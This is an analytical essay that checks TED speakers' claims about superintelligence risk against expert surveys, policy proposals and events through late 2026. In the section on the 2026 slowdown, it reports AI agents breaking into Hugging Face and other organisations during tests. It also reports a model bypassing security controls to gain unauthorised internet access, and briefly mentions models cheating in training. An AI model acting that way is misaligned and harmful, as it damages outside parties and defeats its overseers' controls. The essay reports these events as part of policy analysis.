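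*Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a write-up for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, presented Harris as arguing that uncontrolled AI is one of the most pressing issues of our time. Harris's argument about time does not establish this. To rank AI above pandemics or climate change, he needed some estimate of how likely the danger was and how soon it might come, but he had told his audience that the timing was beside the point.

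### What changed in 2023

Yudkowsky's guess of zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer is hard to convert into years. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in 2017. An earlier advance of similar size arguably came in 2012, when deep neural networks were shown to recognise images far better than older programs. If such breakthroughs come every five years, two more would take about a decade. But "zero" means that existing methods might be enough with more computing power, in which case superintelligence could have been very close. Nobody knows when breakthroughs will come, so the real range is wider still.

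Yudkowsky's sense of urgency depended more on the state of safety research. He had worked on alignment for two decades and considered himself to have failed. He reported that this had not been nearly enough time, and said that a six-month moratorium would not close the gap. Harris had made a similar but less bleak argument, saying that nobody knew how long the safety work would take.

Tegmark added the claim that AGI would come soon. In his 2018 talk, he said that Rodney Brooks expected AGI to take hundreds of years, that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis was working to achieve it much sooner, and that most researchers sided with Hassabis and expected it within decades. In 2023, he said that estimates had dropped to a few years, and that some experts expected superintelligence only a few years after AGI. TED made a stronger claim in its description of the 2023 talk, saying that superintelligent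 AI was likely to follow "within a few years".

Tegmark's claim is about what experts believed, and surveys can check it.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Bostrom took his figures from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he and the philosopher Vincent Müller carried out in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2016 and published it in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Grace's research group, AI Impacts, repeated it in 2022 for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

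| Survey | People who answered | Response rate | What the machines must do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 of about 4,270 | 17% | The same | 2060 |
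| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 of about 18,500 | 15% | The same | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents were to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. On stage, Bostrom described the standard as "almost any job", which is a little stricter than "most".

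They sent the questions to four groups, and Bostrom's "2040 or 2050, depending on precisely which group" is a fair summary of the results:

| Group | People who answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at two Oxford conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
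| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

He was less accurate in calling all the respondents "some of the world's leading A.I. experts". That description fits the most cited authors, who gave 29 of the 170 answers. Another 72 came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI, and that group gave the earliest date.

Bostrom described AI passing the village idiot and then, a few moments later, Edward Witten. He did not tell his audience that the median respondent to the same survey gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching the human level, and a 75 per cent chance that they would do so within 30 years.

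The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and the 2023 survey covered a wider set of leading conferences and journals. All three defined the goal as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three points, such as the years for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. To get the dates, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves, rather than taking a simple median. The 2047 date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

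### How the question changes the answer

In each of these later surveys, some people received a different question. It asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. That sounds like the same achievement, and if anything it ought to come earlier, since a machine that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks. The answers were far later:

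| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Different people answered the two questions, so these gaps could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. A likely cause is that the word "occupation" made people think of particular jobs, especially because they had first answered questions about several, including surgeon and truck driver. It is easier to doubt that a machine will replace surgeons than to doubt an abstract statement about tasks.

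The form of the question also affects the answers. Some respondents named the year in which the chance of AGI would reach 50 per cent. Others estimated the chance for a fixed number of years ahead, and their answers implied later dates. This difference suggests that the researchers did not hold firm views about when AGI would arrive, so anyone who quotes one of these dates as expert opinion should also give the question's wording.

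In his 2018 TED talk, Tegmark said that most AI researchers expected AGI within decades, "within the lifetime of many of us". He was right about their answers to the 2016 survey question on tasks, which fits his definition of AGI. When asked about occupations instead, researchers expected to wait until the next century.

### Who answers, and what they know

Between 69 and 85 per cent of the people invited to these surveys did not take part. The 2050 median for the most cited authors means that about 15 of the 100 invited are known to have chosen that year or an earlier one. If people who find AGI exciting or frightening are more willing to respond, the published dates will be too early. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias in 2016 by comparing respondents with non-respondents on measures such as seniority and citations, and found little sign that it had distorted the results. The check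 is useful, but researchers with the same seniority and citation counts can have very different opinions about AGI, so it could miss this bias.

Even a perfect sample would not show whether AI researchers can forecast AI. They know how current systems work, but a forecast needs more than that. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a little over a year apart, the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years closer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. Researchers could reasonably change their minds after such news, but people with good information about a date in the middle of the century would rarely have to revise their estimate by so much. The surveys are better evidence that researchers disagree, and that their opinion was shifting, than of the date itself.

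The shift partly supports Tegmark's second talk. AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey in the same month as the talk. The date was falling fast, as he told the audience, but it was still 24 years away rather than "a few". The shorter estimates came mainly from people at the leading companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In *The transformative potential of AGI*, a talk at TED AI, Legg and Anderson (2023) discussed when AGI might arrive. In the same month as that talk, Legg told Patel that he put the chance at 50 per cent by 2028, a date he had held to for more than a decade. Company leaders see unreleased models first, but they also raise money on the promise of AGI, so their forecasts need as much caution as those of survey volunteers.

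Tegmark (2023) had been less definite that spring in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, which mentioned experts who predicted AGI in 20 years or less. The essay also repeated the often-quoted statistic that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction. This statistic comes from the 2022 survey and is roughly right, but the survey question was about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example, and 48 per cent of respondents gave that at least a 10 per cent chance. A narrower question about people losing control of AI had a median answer of 10 per cent, but only 162 people answered it, and it covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

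### What researchers thought about starting now

The surveys also tested the claim that safety work could not wait. In 2016 Grace and colleagues showed respondents Russell's own description of the danger, which was close to the one he gave at TED the next year. About 70 per cent agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but more than 60 per cent thought that working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

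By 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39 per cent in 2016. They still did not generally think it was more valuable to work on immediately than other problems. In answer to a separate question, about 70 per cent said society should give AI safety research more priority than it had, up from just under half in 2016. These views can be consistent, since someone can want more safety research without wanting it to displace other research. In both periods the speakers saw the problem as more urgent than most of the field did, but the gap had narrowed by 2023.

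### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters still disagree about timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2029. The philosopher Toby Ord gave Robert Wiblin a median of 2038 for AI able to take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress, but did not rule it out within nine months. Tegmark has become more cautious about dates than he was at TED AI. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he said that machines were still well below human level at some tasks, that people's estimates ranged from two to ten years, and that he was "very humble" about the timing.

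Other experts still expect AGI around the middle of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a median forecast of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from its superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. A system counted as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. An expert who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent. In another 2026 publication, the institute warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

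Ord responds to this disagreement by using the whole range of dates to decide what to work on, which improves on Harris's view that the date is irrelevant. He says uncertainty does not entitle anyone to pick the most convenient date. In his view, governments should guard against an early arrival and also begin projects, such as treaties and new institutions, that will be useful only if AGI takes many years.

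Few of the speakers' own statements about timing can be judged right or wrong yet. The median years in Bostrom's survey are still well ahead. His respondents also gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2022, and Grace's respondents gave the same chance by 2025, but the failure of a one-in-ten event to happen does not show that the forecast was bad. Yudkowsky's guess has no deadline, and people would disagree about what counts as a breakthrough. If training models to reason at length before they answer was a breakthrough, it was one of the two he allowed for. TED's "within a few years" will be the first that can be judged, since nearly three years have passed.

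Narrower predictions are easier to judge. Respondents to Grace's 2016 survey expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could write a passable one in 2022. In 2024 Nextgov reported Tegmark's remark that progress had overturned what most AI experts believed about language and knowledge six years earlier. The essay forecast supports him, though it was off by a few years rather than decades. AI could converse like a well-educated person about when Amodei said it might. Russell was right that machines would read an enormous amount, but he expected understanding to come first. Language models instead acquired whatever understanding they have by reading a large part of the internet.

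The advice to start early has held up better than the predicted dates. Bostrom wanted the control problem solved before anyone needed the solution, and 11 years later nobody has solved it, although companies are building far more capable systems than those he described. This supports Harris's second step, that safety work might take longer than people assumed. It is weaker evidence that more work in 2015 would have changed the outcome, because some of the most informative experiments since then, including those on models that cheat in training, required language models that did not exist in 2015.

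## Proposed remedies, checked against what governments and companies did

Bostrom, Harris and Russell mainly asked for research. Starting early helps only if researchers finish in time, and none of the speakers from 2015 to 2017 told the audience what to do if the research took too long. The 2023 speakers wanted governments to act, and two of them wanted part of AI development to stop.

| Speaker | Who should act | What they should do | What would make it happen |
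|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2015 | Researchers | Solve as much of the control problem as possible in advance | Not specified |
| Harris, 2016 | Not specified | Start something like a Manhattan Project on AI safety | Not specified |
| Russell, 2017 | AI researchers, with help from economists and philosophers | Build machines that are uncertain about what people want | Commercial self-interest |
| Marcus, April 2023 | Governments, companies, non-profits and academics | Found a neutral international agency for AI | Agreement among all of them |
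| Yudkowsky, April 2023 | A coalition of states | Ban large training runs | Military force if necessary |
| Tegmark, October 2023 | AI companies and governments | Pause the race to superintelligence and build provably safe tools | Regulation |

Two of the first-wave speakers mentioned stopping AI development and dismissed it. Russell said nothing could be done about the danger of making something smarter than people "except stop doing AI", which he refused to consider because of AI's benefits and because it was his profession. Harris thought development was already under way and there was "no brake to pull". In the closing lines that Daily Grail quotes, Bostrom did not say whether development should go ahead if the control problem was still largely unsolved.

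### Harris's Manhattan Project

Harris wanted an effort like the Manhattan Project to find out how to avoid an arms race and align AI with human interests. The original project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a US government programme that employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Harris did not say who should run or pay for the AI project.

Three months after Harris's talk, Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and others founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that promotes good practice. A York University commentary asked whether this was the answer he had hoped for. The Partnership was much less than he had asked for, and its only connection to his talk is the timing.

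AI spending did reach the scale of the Manhattan Project, but most of it went into building AI. Tegmark said in Lisbon in 2024 that investment in AI had exceeded the project's inflation-adjusted budget, Nextgov reported. Safety teams have remained small by comparison. In late 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

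### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, about four weeks before TED2023, so that year's talks cannot have prompted it. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 1,000 people signed at first, and the total had passed 30,000 by October, according to *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), which Tegmark submitted to a US Senate forum a week after his second TED talk.

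Tegmark told the senators that the pause was meant to let institutions, scientific understanding and safety tools catch up. He complained that many headlines had missed the crucial point that research on making existing systems more accurate and reliable would continue. Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he endorsed the letter despite some concerns about its details.

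No leading laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, launched a new AI company in July. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was criticising the letter when he said it, so this hardly counts as compliance.

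The letter calling for a pause failed because, as Boeree explained in her talk about competition, a laboratory that stopped alone would lose ground to its rivals. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but nobody had a system for verifying it, and no government stepped in when the companies carried on.

### Yudkowsky's ban and its enforcement

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it. A week after it appeared, TIME published his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no end date and no exceptions for governments or armies. He would have liked to exempt AI trained only for biology, but was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

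The ban targets training because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Governments can look for the buildings and track sales of the chips. Yudkowsky also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone may use, lowered over the years as better algorithms reduced the amount needed. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, the limit would have to fall to a thirty-second of its original level after five years to keep that model out of reach. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller and more ordinary clusters of computers, so the ban would become harder to enforce over time.

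At TED he gave a shorter version, which he called his "best bad take", and said he did not expect it to happen. It included being willing to risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not signed the agreement. He starts from the premise that one sufficiently advanced training run could kill everyone on Earth. A country outside the agreement would then endanger its members as much as a country inside it, so the members need some way to stop non-members that they can't persuade.

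When the host asked about extreme measures, Yudkowsky said that all international agreements tend ultimately to rest on force. This is too sweeping. Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, but did not threaten them with military force. Many trade and arms control agreements last because each side expects that if it broke the agreement, the other would too, and it would lose more than it gained.

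But that kind of retaliation takes time. A few years of cheating on refrigerants does limited damage, and other countries can still respond. If Yudkowsky's premise is right, a single violation could leave nobody to respond, so the success of ordinary treaties does not answer his argument. A better objection is that a coalition need not rely mainly on force. It could withhold chips from countries that refused to join, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Some of his defenders on the Effective Altruism Forum also expected diplomacy and economic sanctions to come before any air strike.

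Commenters there pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would follow a strike on China. Israel's attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 began 12 days of open war, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons either.

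The most disputed passage of Yudkowsky's TIME article said that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* accused him of asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy was likely to cause. One forum commenter thought the policy made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the risk of extinction above 99 per cent, but was insane for anyone who put it below 20 per cent.

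The case for Yudkowsky's ban depends heavily on whether it would work, not just on the risk of extinction, and he offered little evidence that it would work. As a rough calculation, suppose that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, and count only people now alive. A ban that lowers the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points would then justify up to 20 points of extra risk of nuclear war. Someone who puts the extinction risk at 20 per cent could accept that trade if the ban would halve it. But if countries would build the same systems in secret, and the ban lowered the risk by only one point, it would justify no more than two points of extra nuclear risk.

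The host also asked whether Yudkowsky drew a line anywhere or thought that anything was justified. He replied that he had not proposed violence by individuals and that the "killer argument" against it was that it would not work. He reasoned that an attacker who destroyed one laboratory would leave the others running, and that only states and international agreements could stop them all. This answer is consistent with the rest of his position, but he did not say on stage that such violence would be wrong.

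### Marcus's agency and the safety institutes

Marcus wanted a global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI, supported by governments, large technology companies, academics and the public. In his essay, the agency would bring these groups together to find technical solutions and rules. In TED's description of his talk, it would also regulate the technology, which is a bigger task because a regulator needs legal powers that only states can give it, while a research body can start work once it has funding. After TED, he looked for collaborators and asked philanthropists for money.

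The British government instead held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up a national safety institute to test advanced models, and several other countries followed.

These institutes do some of the technical work Marcus had in mind. They employ specialists who can examine a model before its release, which few governments could have done in 2022. But each institute answers to its own government, and the British and American ones depend largely on companies' voluntary cooperation and cannot block a release. Those two have also shifted focus. In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States renamed its own the Center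 for AI Standards and Innovation.

The United Nations came closer to Marcus's plan for a global body. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting where governments discuss AI. The panel assesses evidence but has no power to regulate.

### Tegmark's licences and the 2025 statement

At TED AI, Tegmark called for pausing the race to superintelligence while other AI development continued. In his Senate statement, he explained how a government might do this. Developers of powerful general systems would have to show that a system was safe, and would need independent audits and a licence before releasing it. They would also have to register large purchases of computing power and large training runs. A new federal authority would oversee them, and they would be liable for harm their systems caused.

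He divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general systems and uncontrollable ones, and wanted no licences for the third kind until protections were certain to be adequate. Superintelligence fell into the third kind because he defined it as uncontrollable. A regulator would still have to decide before a training run which kind of system it would produce, and developers often can't predict what a larger model will be able to do. The definition also fits poorly with the hope he expressed in his TED talk that mathematical proof could keep even very powerful AI under control.

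Six days after that statement, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. The order had been in preparation for months. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws requires companies to get a licence to train a model or forbids building superintelligence.

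In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Tegmark told The World that heads of AI companies usually said to him privately that superintelligence was inevitable, and so dangerous that only they could build it safely. He answered that human cloning could also have made somebody a lot of money, but people found it repugnant and banned it.

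The bans on human cloning show that governments can prohibit a technology that people are able to develop. But cloning is an easier case than AI, because no large industry depended on it when countries banned it. By 2025, AI companies had investors, customers and governments that wanted them to continue.

Tegmark's plan for other countries was less warlike than Yudkowsky's. In Lisbon he proposed that the United States and China first adopt safety standards at home and then jointly press the rest of the world to stop developing AGI, according to Nextgov. He thought neither government had an incentive to build something that would take away its power. This reasoning works if both governments believe they would lose control, but a government that expects to keep control still has a reason to race.

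### The slowdown of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a group that evaluates AI agents, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September another OpenAI model bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and that the company stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models.

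Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that September arguing that progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up, and Altman agreed. At the end of the month, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to slow down.

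AI was also at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with President Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, but not on a limit. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argued that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The incident channel could help with the warning signs, but the two governments still had no enforceable brakes. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed that month's calls for a slower pace and asked for practical solutions.

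On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay and smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. He asked Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

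The waiting period is meant to slow an intelligence explosion. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four. Training time would reduce both numbers. The rule limits how often models can improve their successors but not how much, so a single large jump could still surprise people.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability, with new safeguards at each threshold. They argued that even an obedient system could become hard to control if people no longer understood its decisions. This brought their position closer to Tegmark's, although he wanted no superintelligence for now and they wanted to approach it in stages. Nobody can reliably measure how much smarter than people a machine is, as their plan requires.

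| Proposal or decision | What stops | For how long | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least 6 months | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs | No end date | States, by force if necessary |
| Chip proposal, October 2026 | Training of new frontier models | About 10 years | Governments, through chip makers |
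| Anthropic, November 2026 | Main training of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model to develop successors | 60 to 90 days | A US agency |

The chip proposal comes from more than two dozen researchers, two of whom explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. People could still use AI, and a country that wanted to cheat would struggle to buy the equipment. This offers much of what Yudkowsky wanted with less need for air strikes, though governments would still have to monitor or retire the training chips already in use. Nautilus noted in November that the United States and China had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

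Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan relies on a regulator nobody controls and that large companies would use the rules to shut out small ones. The second objection is reasonable for audits, which cost small companies proportionally more. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which most disadvantages whichever company has the newest model, because rivals can use the time to catch up. Google had released four frontier models in the weeks before Amodei's announcement, according to Freedom Bunker.

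### Would one disaster end the industry?

Russell expected companies to make their machines safe out of self-interest. He told the audience that one household robot that cooked the family cat would end the whole industry.

The AI industry, including OpenAI, survived the incidents of 2026. The Axios report *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) relied on unnamed sources, but if it is roughly right, customers were spending much more with OpenAI than in August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In November, according to UA.News, it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history. Few of those investors can have expected another incident to destroy the company, though the share sale does not show what customers thought.

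In Russell's example, the cat belongs to the customer, who is also the person most upset. The agents of 2026 attacked outsiders during training and tests, so people who paid for a chatbot or a coding assistant lost nothing and had little reason to cancel. The incidents therefore only partly test his claim. A model that emptied its own users' bank accounts would be a closer equivalent.

Driverless taxis are closer to household robots. In October 2023 a taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. The accident helped put Cruise out of business, but the industry survived, and Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

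Tegmark's Senate statement contains a better example for Russell's argument. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the United States authorised no new nuclear power plants for more than 30 years. Orders for reactors had already been falling, so the accident was not the only cause. But the industry did not prevent the accident, even with that much to lose. Engineers at the company that made the faulty mechanism had noticed the flaw beforehand and failed to warn customers.

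Self-interest did have some effect in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). According to Business Standard, the company said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. Russell's argument considers the damage from a disaster but omits this disadvantage of releasing a model later than competitors.

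Delaying a model can be worth far more to the world than to the company that makes it. In an invented example, a company worth $1 trillion can lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point if it delays a model at a cost of $20 billion. The most it can lose in a disaster is its own value, so the delay saves it at most $10 billion on average, which is less than the delay costs. If the disaster would cost the world $100 trillion, the same delay saves the world $1 trillion on average, or 50 times what it costs. Tegmark's proposal to make developers liable would help with smaller disasters, but a company can't pay out more than it has.

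The incentive is also weakest against the failure Bostrom feared most. Customers punish faults they can see, but the AI in his example, whose goal is to make people smile, behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

### Bostrom, Harris and Russell on slowing down

Russell has moved furthest from his TED talk. He signed the pause letter in 2023 and the statement against superintelligence in 2025, which he described as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Both documents allow AI research, so he has not accepted the option he rejected on stage, to stop doing AI. But he no longer relies on companies' self-interest to get the safety work done first.

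In May 2023, Harris, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down, so Harris's signature does not show whether he now thinks AI development can be slowed.

Bostrom never wanted to prevent superintelligence. He said it would be a tragedy if nobody ever developed it, according to the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence: can we control it?* (2016). His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. They will all die without superintelligence, he argues, so building it is like risky surgery for a fatal illness. If people have about 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing, building it raises life expectancy unless the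 chance of disaster exceeds about 97 per cent.

The figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If safety research is progressing quickly, waiting can be better than either, because a short delay would remove a lot of risk and lead to few deaths. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but little from a delay. For many of the cases he considered, Bostrom favoured moving quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully. The pause letter would have stopped the work much earlier. Amodei's waiting period is closer to Bostrom's idea, since people would study a finished model before it helped to build the next one.

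## What speakers assumed about their audience, checked against reports and polls

People will not support research on AI safety, let alone a ban on training runs, unless they think the danger deserves their attention. Bostrom, Harris and Russell each spent part of their talks trying to persuade their audiences that it does. Yudkowsky went straight to his argument, and Tegmark cited warnings from the heads of the leading AI companies.

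### Three answers to doubters

Bostrom raised the objection himself within the first 20 seconds of his talk, according to the transcript on Amara, saying that some people find his subject "science fiction-y, far out there, crazy". He replied that the present is strange too. If Earth had formed a year ago, he said, humans would be 10 minutes old and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. He also showed a graph of world output over the past 10,000 years, which rises sharply at the end.

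This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that the future will resemble the recent past. But it is compatible with any radical prediction, from nuclear war to a city on Mars, and gives no special reason to expect superintelligence. Bostrom's argument for expecting superintelligence relied on his comparison of ape and human brains.

Harris expected some listeners to find the danger far-fetched, but he first addressed the problem that the audience would enjoy hearing about it. He said that nobody would think "I like this TED Talk" if he told them their grandchildren would probably starve, but that most of them would find death by science fiction "kind of cool". He admitted that he couldn't summon the right emotion either.

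Harris's own talk illustrates the problem. He joked about Justin Bieber becoming president and about a future of Frisbee and massages. The transcript marks laughter seven times, compared with three in Bostrom's and 14 in Russell's. These counts are rough because transcribers differ in what they note, but all three speakers clearly used jokes to keep people listening to an unpleasant subject. The jokes may also have made the danger easier to forget.

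Harris thought AI researchers were partly to blame for the complacency. Some had told people that superintelligence was a long way off and that it would share human values because people would connect it to their brains. He replied that people usually want a technology's safety problems solved before "you stick it inside your head". He also thought it would be easier to build a superintelligence without completing the neuroscience needed to join it to a brain, so in a race somebody would probably do that first.

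Russell asked whether the fear that AI might end the human race came only from "Elon Musk and Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking". None of the three was an AI researcher, so a sceptic could say they didn't understand the field. Russell answered with Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, who said in 1951 that people should "feel greatly humbled" even if they could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power now and then. This shows that the worry was older than Musk's interest in it, although Turing was talking there about humanity's pride rather than its survival. Tegmark later cited Turing's stronger prediction that machines would eventually take control.

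### Did Yudkowsky assume agreement?

Yudkowsky began by saying AI was moving so fast that he had learned only on Friday that he needed to be there. He then described his work on alignment and said he had failed. He never argued that the subject was respectable.

Yudkowsky expected disagreement. He said that some people find it obvious that building something smarter than humanity might go badly, while others arrive with "a very wide range of hopeful thoughts". He said he couldn't have refuted all of these hopes even with 20 minutes and months to prepare. Instead he pointed out that no account of how things would go well had won general scientific support, so it was up to the optimists to produce one. He expected doubters to think superintelligence would turn out to be friendly, whereas Harris had expected them to think it impossible or remote.

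Yudkowsky had time to defend the subject in his six-minute talk, but he did not. Bostrom spent about 55 seconds answering the charge of science fiction, Harris about 90 seconds on the audience's feelings, and Russell about 45 seconds on who else was worried, which was between 5 and 10 per cent of each talk. The same share of six minutes is 17 to 37 seconds, and Yudkowsky spent longer than that introducing himself. He seems to have assumed that his listeners were interested, but not that they agreed with him.

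Yudkowsky said that with more time he would have explained why current methods cannot produce a superintelligence that likes people or follows orders. The host, Chris Anderson, began by asking him how an AI could destroy humanity and why it would want to. Bostrom and Russell had both covered the second question in their talks. Yudkowsky had spent years among people who already knew the answers, and he may have overestimated how much of the argument a general audience could fill in.

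In 2023, Yudkowsky still told the audience not to expect marching robots with glowing red eyes, just as Bostrom and Harris had each shown a picture of menacing robots in order to dismiss it. He seems to have assumed that people still got their idea of a dangerous machine from films, even though ChatGPT had made AI familiar.

### Tegmark's witnesses

In October 2023 Tegmark cited two people who were building the technology. Sam Altman had warned that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei had estimated a 10 to 25 per cent risk. This was much better evidence of concern inside the field than Russell could offer in 2017, when his most famous living examples were outsiders.

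Altman was describing the worst outcome in his warning, and he said in the same interview that he was more worried in the short term about accidental misuse. Amodei's estimate was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which includes disasters that many people would survive. Company heads also have mixed motives for warnings, as they do for forecasts, because both are ways of telling investors that the product is powerful. The warnings are evidence that informed people took the danger seriously, but not of how large it is.

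TED's descriptions of the talks changed in a similar way. In 2015 it attributed the claim that machines would overtake people to Bostrom alone. Its blurb for *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (Yudkowsky, 2023) again presented the warning as the speaker's own. When it released Tegmark's talk that December, it attributed the fear of superintelligent AI to "top researchers and experts". TED writes these descriptions to attract viewers, so they show how it thought the subject would sound to the public.

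### How TED staged the subject

Marcus called 2023 the first year in which AI was a central focus at TED. The conference had already grouped talks on the subject in 2017, when Russell spoke in a session called "Our robotic overlords", a title that made the idea sound like a joke. Cool Hunting lists the six speakers in the 2023 session, in order, as Brockman, Choi, Marcus, Yudkowsky, Alexandr Wang and Sal Khan.

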